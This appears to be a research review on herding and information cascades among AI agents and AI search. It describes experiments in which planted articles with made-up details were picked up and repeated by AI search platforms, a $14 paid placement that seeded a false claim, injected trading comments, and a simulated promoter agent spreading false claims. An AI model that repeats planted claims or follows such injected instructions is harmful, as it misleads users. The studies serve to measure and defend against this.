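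Jain and Krishnamurthy also ran their system on real comments, which they grouped into six invented types of user, one harmless and five hateful to different degrees. When the agents started with a belief of 41% or higher that a user was harmless, they soon settled on "harmless" whatever the user's type. A popular starting assumption can therefore mislead agents as much as a few unlucky early choices.

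### Sharing evidence until the crowd knows enough

Jain and Krishnamurthy delay herding by having agents publish their observations at first and their verdicts only later. Publishing observations can expose private information, and longer inputs take more resources to process, so the agents should eventually stop. They choose the stopping time that minimizes the total penalty for wrong decisions, delay and announcing a wrong conclusion. Under certain conditions on these penalties and on the observations, the best rule is to share observations until the public belief crosses a threshold. An algorithm can find a good threshold by trying slightly higher and lower values and moving towards the one with the lower total penalty.

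A simple version of this rule would make the battery forum much more accurate. Suppose people posted their own test results until either answer had a probability of at least 95%, and everyone after that followed the consensus. To reach 95%, one answer would need a lead of four results, which would take about nine posts on average. The forum would then settle on the wrong answer 3.3% of the time, compared with 24.7% or 15.5% (depending on the tie rule) when people posted only verdicts.

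A central controller can't order agents that belong to other companies to reveal what they observed, so the article also considers paying them. In one simulation, a well-chosen payment threshold kept correct classifications at 90% or more at a moderate total cost. These simulations used only two possible states and observations of known reliability. Nobody knows the reliability of most web pages so precisely, but sharing evidence before verdicts doesn't require that precision.

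### Acting alike without seeing each other

Models can also agree because they have read the same documents. Song (2026), in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, tested this with trading agents that could not communicate. The agents received the same cryptocurrency prices and followed the same cautious risk rules, and Song varied how many of their retrieved documents were the same. As the overlap rose from none to all of the documents, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. The agents' combined positions became more volatile, while their average profits did not systematically improve.

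Song calls this herding, but no agent's choice influenced another's, so it isn't a cascade. It is closer to a common error from a shared source, or to common knowledge when the source is right. If the agents' errors had a correlation of 0.41, any number of agents would be equivalent to at most 2.4 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of sources. At a correlation of 0.04, the limit would be 25.

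In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in groups of agents that do communicate. When each agent takes in only a narrow part of what it is exposed to, the effective number of independent opinions stays bounded no matter how many agents join.

Greater capability may make this kind of agreement more common. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remaining behaviour was more strongly correlated between more capable models, whether or not they came from the same company. With only seven models the trend is uncertain, but it is compatible with the Music Lab result, because a capable model may give less weight to what others chose and still choose the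 same thing.

Whether such agreement does harm depends on the information the models share. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, where the models could see an asset's true value, prices followed that value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round, all saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so some of this effect may come from models following instructions rather than wrongly trusting a majority.

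### Whose choices models follow

Models don't treat all earlier choices alike. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a note that up to nine friends, human experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, whichever group was credited with it.

| Type of question | Followed nine experts who were wrong | Followed nine language models that were wrong |
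| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

These figures include mistakes the models would have made anyway. Without any note, they got 10–12% of the reading questions wrong, so nine mistaken language models added only about five percentage points, while nine mistaken experts added about 25. Friends had roughly the same influence as language models.

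When one expert and one language model disagreed, the tested models rarely changed their initial answer. When they did, they moved towards the expert in 81–95% of cases, depending on the type of question. When a friend replaced the expert, most changes were towards the language model. Deferring to experts is usually sensible, but a model that trusts the word "expert" without checking it will also defer to a forum poster who falsely claims expertise.

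Human opinions seem to get their extra weight from the claim of expertise. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 17.4% when the label was "AI assistant" and 11.8% when it was "human participant". Only the increase for AI assistants was statistically significant. These results are compatible with experts having more influence, because a human participant is not necessarily an expert. Bajaj and Tiganj also found that ordinary people had no more influence than language models.

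A single dissenter did not help the models resist the majority the way it helps people. In a classic experiment, one person who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, a correct answer from a member of the majority's own group made no significant difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the dissenter to another, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. The dissenter gave only an answer, though, without the reasons that a test report includes.

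Asking the models to reason step by step cut their conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. Both studies of labels used fixed answers from invented peers, so they don't show how such preferences would affect a cascade. A plausible risk is that a model's answer gains influence when someone republishes it as expert advice, because later models would then give it far more weight than they would give another model's opinion.

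## How claims enter the sources and stay there

The agents in the previous experiments mostly saw each other's choices directly, but public AI systems influence one another largely through the web. For example, someone posts that the battery tolerates fast charging, an AI system repeats the claim, a user turns the answer into an article, and the next system to search finds two pages making the claim instead of one. Researchers have studied the steps of this loop separately, some on live systems and some in simulations.

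### Claims without competition

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, asked ten AI search platforms 120 questions in March 2026. Six of the platforms were Chinese, and the others were ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI search. The answers cited 6,356 web domains a total of 17,211 times, and a few domains received a large share of the citations. The share that went to each platform's 20 most-cited domains ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin.

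This concentration may reflect who owns the sites as well as how popular they are with readers. Wenxin took 24.4% of its citations from Baidu's sites, nearly 14 times those sites' share on other platforms. ByteDance's and Tencent's AI systems also favoured their owners' sites. Any two platforms' top-20 lists usually had little in common, so a claim that reaches one system may not reach another.

Frequent citation also doesn't mean that an editor checked the content. On average, ordinary users can publish on 8.2 of the ten domains a platform cites most, though professionals may have written many of the cited pages.

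Liu and colleagues then tested whether new posts would reach the answers. They published 27 articles, nine on each of three harmless topics, on sites that the platforms often cited. The topics were an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and the familiar debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers. Every article contained made-up details, such as a statistic, that the researchers could recognise in an answer. They asked all ten platforms about the topics every day for a week and collected 1,004 answers.

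| Topic | Platforms that cited an article | Answers citing an article, whole week | Answers citing an article, from the platform's first citation on | Answers with a made-up detail, from the platform's first citation on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | about 39% | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | about 9% | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Programming debate | 3 of 10 | about 5% | 18.8% | 3.5% |

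The last two columns leave out platforms that never cited an article, as well as the days before a platform's first citation. The whole-week figures are a better guide to what users would have seen. (They assume equal numbers of answers for each topic.)

A new claim is easiest to establish on a topic with no existing sources, such as the invented concept. The concept's name appears nowhere else, so the new articles are the only good match for a question that contains it, and they have no established pages to outrank. The model learned nothing about the concept in training, so it has no private evidence against the claim, and a careful reader would find no test report. A claim about a real battery would have to compete with forum posts, reviews and the manufacturer's documents.

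The keyboard and the concept were both fictional, but a system helping someone choose a keyboard can find plenty of pages about real ones. This may be why only three platforms cited the articles about the fictional keyboard. The topics also involved different kinds of questions, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from competing pages.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a soy milk shop, a TV show and a toy. They published only three posts on each, yet nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one platform's answers. Between zero and eight platforms cited each topic, with a median of five, so the first concept had been at the top of the range. Over the week, 32.4% of the 2,100 answers cited one of the posts and 28.8% contained a made-up detail. The results varied more than those for the first concept but were not much weaker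 overall.

These ten topics were empty too, so the replication provides little evidence about claims that face competition. The one that failed was an invented storage box. The platforms seem to have misread its name and answered about something else.

An answer that contains a made-up detail doesn't necessarily endorse it, since one that quoted the invented statistic with a warning would still count as containing it. Platforms can also cite a page and take little from it. Once a platform had begun to cite the keyboard articles, it cited them in 36.4% of its answers, but only 4.7% contained any of their made-up details.

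Companies already sell this kind of exposure as "generative engine optimisation". Liu and colleagues found 13 providers and paid one of them $14 to publicise an invented research technique. The provider published 13 posts within half an hour, and an hour later ByteDance's Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. A single purchase can't show how often such services succeed, and the topic was again one that no other sources covered.

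Falsehoods that are already well known seem less likely to be repeated in AI answers. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Such stories tend to attract news coverage and fact-checks, so a chatbot that searches can usually find evidence against them.

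### When answers become sources

AI systems already cite many pages that AI wrote. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) found higher figures for ChatGPT, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

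The two studies used different detectors, and Druck and Smith also counted pages that mixed human and AI writing. Most of their questions asked for comparisons of things like products or restaurants, and such questions attract a lot of marketing. For their other questions, the January figure was 20.6%, close to Allaham and Diakopoulos's result.

These figures don't show how often a system reads its own answers. Most AI-written pages may have nothing to do with what the system would have answered. But someone might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and write an article about the list in their own words. A detector would classify that article as human-written, although its content came from the model.

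Druck and Smith simulated what happens when a model does read articles based on its own answers. They asked a model the same question ten times, with a set of web pages in the prompt, and had it expand one or more of its answers into online articles. They then gave it these articles as sources, asked the question ten more times and repeated the cycle. The simulation had three variants:

- In "Replace All", the model's articles replaced all its sources in every round.
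- In "Replace One", one article replaced one original source per round, so the originals had all gone by round ten.
- In "Search", the articles joined the originals in a searchable collection, one per round for up to 30 rounds. A retriever then picked the ten passages that best matched the question, so the model's articles had to compete for a place in the prompt.

Druck and Smith counted the answers to a list question as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same things. They counted the answers to other questions as collapsed if a language model judged every pair in a sample of them to be paraphrases. The table combines their results for all models and question types, so the rows are not a strict comparison of the variants.

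| Variant | Simulations | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace All | 158 | 12.7% | 89.2% |
| Replace One | 368 | 7.1% | 87.2% |
| Search | 1,002 | 8.0% | 75.2% |
| All | 1,528 | 8.2% | 79.6% |

As a control, Druck and Smith ran the procedure without adding any of the model's articles. The answers varied as much as expected from random sampling and did not collapse, so repeated asking alone can't explain the result. However, the researchers stopped most of the Search runs after four consecutive rounds in which all the sampled answers matched. Those runs had no chance to diverge again, which may have raised the final figure a little.

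All three model families showed the effect. In the Replace One variant, 69% to 98% of simulations with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 collapsed, depending on the model and type of question. The other simulations used GPT-5.2, and all three models are now several generations old. After one of the model's articles had replaced a source, 22.8% of list questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7% after its articles had replaced every source.

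Chance strongly affects the final answers. When GPT-5.2 named the best streamers on the video site Twitch, one name appeared in half of its first ten answers. An article based on a single answer either includes that name or doesn't, and later answers that rely on the article tend to do the same. After five rounds, the name was in every answer, while another initially common name had disappeared. Nine separate runs ended with different lists, much like the parallel worlds of Music Lab.

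A simple model shows what this kind of drift would do to a factual question. Let x be the share of a system's answers that say "yes" to the battery question. Suppose that each round's answers reproduce the mix of views in their sources without favouring either side. The expected share then stays the same from one round to the next:

E[x in the next round | x in this round] = x in this round.

The share of wrong answers moves up and down by chance until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays because the sources no longer contain the other answer. Its expected value remains at the initial x, so the probability of ending at 1 is also x. If 30% of the answers were wrong at the start, 30% of these loops would end with every answer wrong. The average error rate across loops would not change, but users could no longer discover a problem by asking twice or comparing answers.

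Real models favour some sources over others. In the Replace One variant, GPT-5.2 cited its own articles at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for AI-written originals and 7.4% for human-written ones. Its articles scored higher for relevance and directness, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. Among sources with top marks for directness, relevance and organisation, the model still cited its own almost three times as often as the others (38.2% against 13.3%).

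Druck and Smith interpret this as a bias towards the model's own work, but they can't tell whether the bias is towards the articles' style or their content. The model may instead have cited the articles because they were convenient. Each one answered this exact question and drew on the original sources, so it could support almost any sentence in the next answer. Citing an article alongside its sources would count the same evidence twice, as naive herders do.

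The experiment measured whether answers were the same, not whether they were false. Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, because answers to those should agree. They also added no new human writing. On the real web, people would keep publishing, and an author with new information could bring back an answer that had dropped out. In the first two variants, Druck and Smith assumed that the search tool would find the model's articles.

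Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a search-marketing firm with a commercial interest in the idea that new articles can change AI answers. According to *AI Search Collapse*, the firm's own version of the paper, some of the questions came from Graphite's prompt-tracking tool, and the list questions are a type that marketers target. The firm has published the raw data, so others can check the analysis.

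Answers can stay accurate even as AI-written articles displace the original sources from the top results. For each of 1,000 questions, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten web pages and gradually added 20 articles that a small model had written from those pages, keeping the originals in the collection. By the end, the articles made up 67% of the collection and about 80% of the top ten results. The share of correct answers started at 68% and ended at either 68% or 70%, depending on the ranking method.

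The added articles were correct 66.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the original pages, perhaps because combining several pages removes some errors. But the model wrote all of them from the original pages, never from earlier answers, so the experiment can't show what happens over many rounds.

Yu, Kim and Kim also tried adding articles with deliberate errors. A language model that ranked the results kept almost all of the false articles out of the top ten. With a keyword-based ranker, they took up to 24% of the top places, but the final answers cited hardly any of them. Accuracy with that ranker fell by less than three percentage points when the system also had genuine pages about the same question.

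### One promoter and a shared web

AI assistants can repeat a false claim when nothing on the web contradicts it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from China in which paid services published articles about a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it. The researchers simulated small groups of agents with their own miniature web to study how such claims spread.

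Most groups had six agents. One, the promoter, had instructions to argue for a false claim. The other five, here called readers, had no instructions to favour either side. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched the simulated web for the claim and saw the top three results, along with messages from its neighbours and its own notes from earlier rounds. It then accepted the claim, rejected it or answered "uncertain". Readers who accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which others could find in the next round.

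The promoter started one round before the readers. Until then, the web contained only background pages on related subjects, none of which mentioned the thing the promoter was about to invent. All support for the claim therefore originated with the promoter, who had no evidence for it.

The researchers wrote 540 false claims, ranging from unremarkable ones, such as a real pop group gaining a new member, to impossible ones. When they asked models about the claims without any other information, no model accepted more than 9.1% of them. In the simulation, acceptance among readers reached 96.0% for Qwen3-32B. The table shows results for groups in which every agent could message every other agent.

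| Model of the five readers | Accepted when asked directly | Accepted when the promoter used the same model | Accepted when the promoter used Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |

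The two Claude models and GPT-5.5, all from 2026, resisted much better than the others, especially when the small Qwen3-8B model wrote the promoter's material. More capable promoters may write more convincing articles, or models may be more likely to accept text in their own style. The last column covers only 100 of the claims, so small differences in it mean little. The test included none of today's leading models.

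Accepting an unremarkable claim from one article can be reasonable, since pop groups do sometimes gain members. Accepting an impossible claim is harder to justify. Four Qwen models accepted an average of 82.4% of the impossible claims in the simulation, but none when asked directly. This counts as a failure under the definition of herding used here, because the models could already reject the claims. They accepted 98.1% of the claims about commerce and 72.4% of those about mathematics.

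Search influenced readers far more than messages or notes did. In tests with Qwen3-8B, readers accepted 85.0% of the claims when they could only search, 27.5% when they could only exchange messages, and 6.6% when they had only their notes. They accepted 29.8% with both messages and notes, and 84.4% with all three, so adding messages and notes to search did not increase acceptance.

The readers' own articles hardly mattered either. When readers published nothing, acceptance was 83.1%. In another test, a model with no contact with other agents read ten search results once. Acceptance was 88.1% when one result was a false article and at least 98% when five or more were. Repetition therefore had some effect, but the agents agreed mostly because a shared source led them to the same error. They would probably have made it without seeing what the others thought.

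In at least one run, another agent's agreement did seem to change a reader's answer. A GPT-5.5 reader searched for an invented Xiaomi wristband, found one article about it, and answered "uncertain", noting that this was not enough independent evidence. In the next round, it received a message from a neighbour who accepted the claim, then accepted the claim too and published its own article. The neighbour's view can't have been independent evidence, because everything about the wristband came from the promoter.

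The agents also carried these false beliefs into later tasks. After the discussion, Yu and colleagues asked the readers for three recommendations in the relevant category, such as three members of the pop group worth following. Between 13% and 76% of the answers included the invented item, depending on the model and whether it could search again. Searching again lowered this share by only two to five percentage points for most models.

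### Why false claims last

In some of Yu and colleagues' runs, the promoter stopped posting after the first few rounds, but its articles stayed on the simulated web. Over the next five rounds, acceptance changed by at most 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. When the promoter kept posting, acceptance ended at most 2.6 points higher. They tested this only with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

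Readers who could only search accepted about as many claims as readers who had every channel, so the remaining articles probably did the most to sustain the belief. But the promoter seems to have been active throughout the tests of each separate channel. To settle the question, the researchers would have had to remove the articles and leave the readers' notes in place.

On the live web, deleting an article doesn't immediately remove its claim from AI answers. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 of their articles after 11 days. The platforms had stopped citing the articles about programming by the next day. But Doubao was still citing those about the invented concept when the study ended four days later, perhaps because it relied on stored copies.

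Yu and colleagues also compared four ways to limit false beliefs, using Qwen3-8B and a promoter that withdrew at round five.

| Measure | Start | Claims accepted at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 84.4% |
| "Official source" labels on the background pages | First round | 83.4% |
| A reminder to judge independently and assess the sources | First round | 79.7% |
| One article refuting the claim | After round five | 57.1% |
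| A notice to every reader that the claim was false | After round five | 27.8% |

The labels had little chance of working. The background pages were about real products, people or places and never mentioned the invented one, so making them more credible gave readers no reason to reject the claim. The reminder gave readers no new information about the claim either.

The refutation addressed the claim, but readers had to find it through searches that each returned only three results. By that time the web could contain up to 30 articles supporting the claim, five by the promoter and the rest by readers. The notice, by contrast, reached every reader directly.

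Cascade theory predicts that a wrong consensus should be easier to correct than this, because a little new public information can end a cascade. The claims' survival after the promoter withdrew is consistent with the theory, since the withdrawal gave readers no new information, but the refutation did. Readers who understood that all the support came from one promoter without evidence should have gone back to accepting about 4.1% of the claims, the share Qwen3-8B accepted when asked directly, but they still accepted 57.1%.

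One likely reason is correlation neglect. A reader who finds two supporting articles and one refutation may count two against one, although both supporting articles trace back to the same promoter. People in a cascade can also return to their own evidence, such as a home test, but these readers had only general knowledge. Each search could also return the old articles as if they were new evidence, and readers' notes from earlier rounds often already supported the claim. A more capable model might give the refutation its proper weight, but Yu and colleagues tested corrections only on Qwen3-8B.

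Publishing a correction doesn't always work on the real web either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about the content and claims.

The notice was the most effective correction in the simulation, but it would be hard to reproduce outside it. No one can send a message to every AI system, and someone would first have to establish that the claim is false. The notice also gave no reasons for its verdict and told readers not to treat the claim as fact, so they may partly have been following an instruction. They might have abandoned a true claim just as readily, but the experiment didn't test this because all 540 claims were false.

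## Changing what is retrieved

A company that runs an AI system can't correct the whole web, but it can change what the system retrieves. Economists and search researchers have proposed several ways to keep a crowd from settling on a wrong answer, or to get it to abandon one. Most of these proposals predate AI search, so the evidence for them comes mainly from theory, databases and experiments with people.

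### Letting some people judge alone

One proposal is to make some people decide before they can see anyone else's choice. *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2002) evaluates this strategy from the perspectives of a social planner and of a firm whose product is either valuable or worthless. Bikhchandani and colleagues call these early deciders "sacrificial lambs". They have only their own evidence, but their choices reveal it to everyone who decides later.

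The sacrifice can be very small. In the battery forum where tests are right 70% of the time and undecided people follow their own test, the crowd settles on the wrong answer 15.5% of the time. If the first ten people post without seeing one another's answers, this falls to 6.3%, and with twenty such people, to 2.2%. Each of the ten is right 70% of the time instead of at most 84.5%, so together they lose fewer than 1.5 correct answers on average. In a forum of a thousand people, the other 990 gain about 90 correct answers on average.

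A website could apply this by hiding scores and earlier replies from a random sample of readers and ranking posts by those readers' votes alone. A search company could have raters judge pages without seeing links, votes or rank. Neither measure corrects the votes a site already has, so old pages would need new judgements. Language models could supply these cheaply, but their errors are correlated, so ten models would provide less information than ten independent testers.

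*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes isolating groups instead of individuals. In its model, a platform splits its early users into "focus groups" whose members see only their own group's reviews. By chance, the groups try different options, and the platform then shows everyone else the pooled reviews. This provably prevents users from herding onto a worse option, which can happen when every user sees every review. But the platform learns slowly because it fixes the amount of testing in advance, so it tests bad options too much or close contenders too little. A better version adds users who see several groups' results and keep testing only if the options still look close.

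There is some evidence from human experiments that early mistakes do more harm when people see more of the choices made before theirs. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) compares densely connected groups, in which people saw many earlier choices, with groups in which they saw few. In the dense groups, each misleading signal among the first fifth of participants lowered the accuracy of the last fifth by an extra 2.5 percentage points. The dense groups did very badly more often, but they also did very well more often, so isolation prevents some good herds as well as bad ones.

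### Trying what nobody has tried

A crowd can also miss the better option because nobody tests it. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies a platform that has records of how earlier choices turned out and recommends one of two options to each new user. Users see only the recommendation and have no other evidence. Each user wants the best result for themselves, while the platform is designed to achieve the best average result.

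In their example, option A pays between −1 and 5 and option B between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely. Each payoff stays the same once someone has discovered it. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first user takes A. If the platform publishes the result, the next user will try B only if A paid less than 0, which happens one time in six.

The platform can do better by keeping the result secret and recommending B whenever A's payoff was below 1. A user who gets this recommendation knows only that A's payoff was between −1 and 1. Because that averages 0, which is no better than what they expect from B, they are willing to try B, and the chance of a trial doubles to one in three. The platform can get later users to try B even when A's payoff was above 1, because a recommendation might now mean that someone has already tried B and found it better.

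Kremer and colleagues proved that the number of users who have to explore stays below a fixed limit no matter how many users there are. The average loss per user therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of users. They also cite a real example, the navigation app Waze, whose president acknowledged that it sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route.

The method depends on secrecy. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) explains that it works because the platform knows more than any one user. In a related model by Che and Hörner, the best policy is to recommend a new product to some users more favourably than the evidence warrants. The platform does this rarely at first, then more often, and stops once the evidence against the product is strong enough. Immorlica and colleagues object that people may not follow recommendations given without supporting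 information, so their own platform shows users real reviews.

An AI system would be hard to defend if it occasionally recommended the less likely answer to see what happened. The user in the battery example might ruin a battery, and the system would probably never receive that feedback. Reading pages that few people have read is a safer way to explore, because the system can evaluate a page before any user acts on it.

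*Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) proposes a ranking method that gives unread pages a chance of being seen. The setting k is the first position an unread page can take, and r is the share of positions from k onward that are open to unread pages.

1. Put all pages without a recorded visitor in a pool and shuffle them.
2. Rank the remaining pages by popularity.
3. Put the top k − 1 popular pages at the start of the results.
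4. For each later position, take the next page from the pool with probability r, and otherwise the next popular page. If one list runs out, use the other.

They recommend r = 0.1 and k = 1 or 2. With k = 2, the top result never moves.

Suppose 100 pages match the battery question and 20 of them, including the test report, have no visitors yet. Under strict popularity ranking, the report comes 81st at best, so an AI system that reads only the top ten never reads it. With r = 0.1 and k = 2, each of positions 2 to 10 has a 10% chance of going to a page from the pool, and the report is one of 20 equally likely pages. Its chance of reaching the top ten is therefore 9 × 0.1 / 20 = 4.5%. If human visits fall with position as in Cho and Roy's model, the report's share of visits rises from about one in 2,000 to one in 320.

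The other 19 unread pages get the same chance, and many of them may not be worth reading. On average, they take up nearly one of the ten places. The report also leaves the pool after its first recorded visit and then has to compete on popularity, so the method helps it only until that visit.

Pandey and colleagues tested a variant on a website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers. The site ranked items strictly by popularity for half of the users, and inserted unseen items in random order from position 21 for the other half. In the last 15 of the 45 days, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the second group. This result is encouraging, but each group produced only one ranking history, and Music Lab showed how much such histories can differ by chance. In the researchers' simulations, random promotion brought no benefit when the average page already had a thousand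 visits a day.

In AI search, a user may read the answer and never open the promoted page. The operator would then need another way to measure the page's usefulness, such as whether the answer relied on it, and that measure would reflect the model's own biases. Users who asked the same question would also get different sources.

Promoting pages at random helps only when it brings in pages with evidence that the crowd has not used. Randomly sampling existing opinions is not a substitute for that evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that wrong cascades can last forever when each person sees a random sample of earlier choices, even a sample of one. Similarly, a random selection from a forum where most posts are copied contains mostly copies.

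### Reasons and proof

In cascade theory, people who can see the evidence behind earlier choices keep learning. A retriever can apply this by looking for measurements, methods and arguments, and by leaving vote counts out of the ranking and the prompt. A system could search for the battery's capacity before and after fast charging instead of searching for the user's question. The test report would match that query better than any of the five posts would.

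Bikhchandani and colleagues warn that wrong cascades can persist when people pass on only part of their evidence, and that people often leave out reasons they got from others. In one model they discuss, more precise reviews can even raise the chance of a wrong cascade, because a convincing review of one product stops people from trying another.

A retriever that favours measurements also rewards people who invent them. The made-up statistics that Liu and colleagues planted reached many AI answers. Real measurements can come from someone with an interest in the result, such as the battery's manufacturer. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that such material can be accurate and useful, and that the harm comes when the answer presents it as independent. Its framework first identifies the kinds of question that need a closer look at sources, then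 decides whether to pass each page on, add context, exclude it or send it for review. The same publisher can therefore be treated differently for different questions.

*False Cascades and the Cost of Truth*, a Toulouse working paper by Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), models evidence that nobody can fake. Each person sees the earlier choices, receives a private signal about a claim and can pay a cost c to investigate. If the claim is true, an investigation produces proof with probability p. If the claim is false, it never does. Anyone who publishes proof gets a reward V, and everyone afterwards knows that the claim is true. A correct choice is worth 1.

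Take someone whose own signal exactly cancels the crowd's view, so that they think the claim is 50% likely. Without investigating, they will be right half the time. If they investigate, they find proof with probability p/2, in which case they are certainly right and also earn V. If they find nothing, they reject the claim, which is correct in the half of cases where it is false. Investigating therefore pays if

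½p(1 + V) ≥ c.

With p = 0.8 and no reward, a person would pay up to 40% of the value of a correct choice to check the claim. A reward of 1 doubles this to 80%. A check is worth less to people who still think the claim is less than 50% likely after seeing their own signal, so a firm consensus discourages the checks that could overturn it.

In the model, only true claims have proof, so the result depends on how the claim is worded. People on the battery forum wrongly reject the claim "fast charging damages this battery", which a laboratory can prove. If they wrongly believed that fast charging did damage the battery, nobody could publish a refutation. Someone who looked for proof and found none might change their own post, but others would see only one more opinion.

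For an AI system, investigating could mean following a claim to its original data, repeating a calculation or paying for access to a report. This takes time and money, and most of the benefit goes to later users. Cheredina and Lukyanov calculate that a subsidy of c − ½p(1 + V), where that is positive, would be enough to make people at the 50% point investigate. A company that answers the same question thousands of times has a better reason to fund this work than any single user does, if it stores what it finds.

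Their results come from theory and simulation, and proof is less reliable in practice. They also consider investigations that produce false proof with a small probability ε. Proof then raises a belief of μ to μp / (μp + (1 − μ)ε) instead of to certainty. With μ = 30%, p = 0.8 and ε = 5%, the new belief is 87%. A belief that high would still end most cascades, including some correct ones when the proof is false.

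### Finding out who copied whom

A retriever that finds evidence may still return five sources that all repeat the same evidence. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention two false stories that spread from source to source, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines. Counting the sources would have made both stories look well confirmed.

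*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method that uses shared mistakes to detect copying between sources. Two careful sources will often agree on the truth without copying, but independent sources will rarely make the same mistake because there are many ways to be wrong.

They illustrate this with five sources, S1 to S5, that list the employers of five researchers. S1 is right about everyone. S4 and S5 copied from S3 and introduced some errors of their own. A majority vote is wrong about three researchers, because S3 and its copies outvote S1 and S2. But S3, S4 and S5 share several wrong employers, which suggests copying, while S1 and S2 agree only where both are right. Without S4 and S5, the vote is right about four researchers. For the fifth, the remaining sources name three different employers, and S1's better record on the other four researchers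 breaks the tie.

The method turns this into a probability for each pair of sources. Let α be the probability, before comparing them, that one copied from the other. Let c now be the share of a copier's facts that it copied, ε the error rate of independent sources, and n the number of possible wrong values for each fact. If the two sources share kₜ true facts and k_f false ones and differ on k_d, the odds that one copied are

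α/(1 − α) · (1 + cε/(1 − ε))^kₜ · (1 − c + cn/ε)^k_f · (1 − c)^k_d.

If α = 0.2, c = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and n = 10, each shared true fact multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared error multiplies them by about 40, and each difference divides them by five.

Two of the battery posts might each make ten claims about details such as the battery's weight and capacity. If they agree on eight true claims and differ on two, the probability of copying is 4%. If two of the eight shared claims are wrong, the probability is 98%. A measure of overall similarity would give both cases the same score because the posts agree equally often.

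The method then reduces the votes of likely copiers. If the four later posts certainly copied from the early one, each still has a 20% chance of having reached its "yes" independently, so it counts as 0.2 of a vote. "Yes" still wins, with 1.8 votes from the five posts against one from the test report, so detecting the copies doesn't settle the question by itself. Dong and colleagues also give more weight to accurate sources. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, 0.6 for a post and 0.8 for the report, 1.8 posts give odds of about 2 to 1 for "yes". The report gives odds of 4 to 1 for "no", so the combined probability of "yes" is about 34%.

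The method has to know which claims are false to find copiers, and vice versa, so Dong and colleagues start with rough estimates of both and revise them in turn. It also needs many claims to compare. Five posts that just say "yes, it's fine" offer only one, so a retriever would have to use other signs of copying, such as links, dates or shared phrases.

Dong and colleagues report that the method significantly improved accuracy on both synthetic and real data. But it works on tables of facts, so a system would first have to extract those facts from web pages, and an extraction mistake could look like an error that two sources share.

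### Copies, variety and false balance

Once a retriever has an estimate of who copied whom, it can group pages by origin and count each group once. For the battery question, it would return the early post and the test report, plus anything later posters added from personal experience.

Removing near-duplicates is simpler and takes less work than tracing where each source got its claim, but it compares only wording. It can miss reworded copies, and it can delete an independent confirmation if two laboratories describe the same finding in the same standard phrases.

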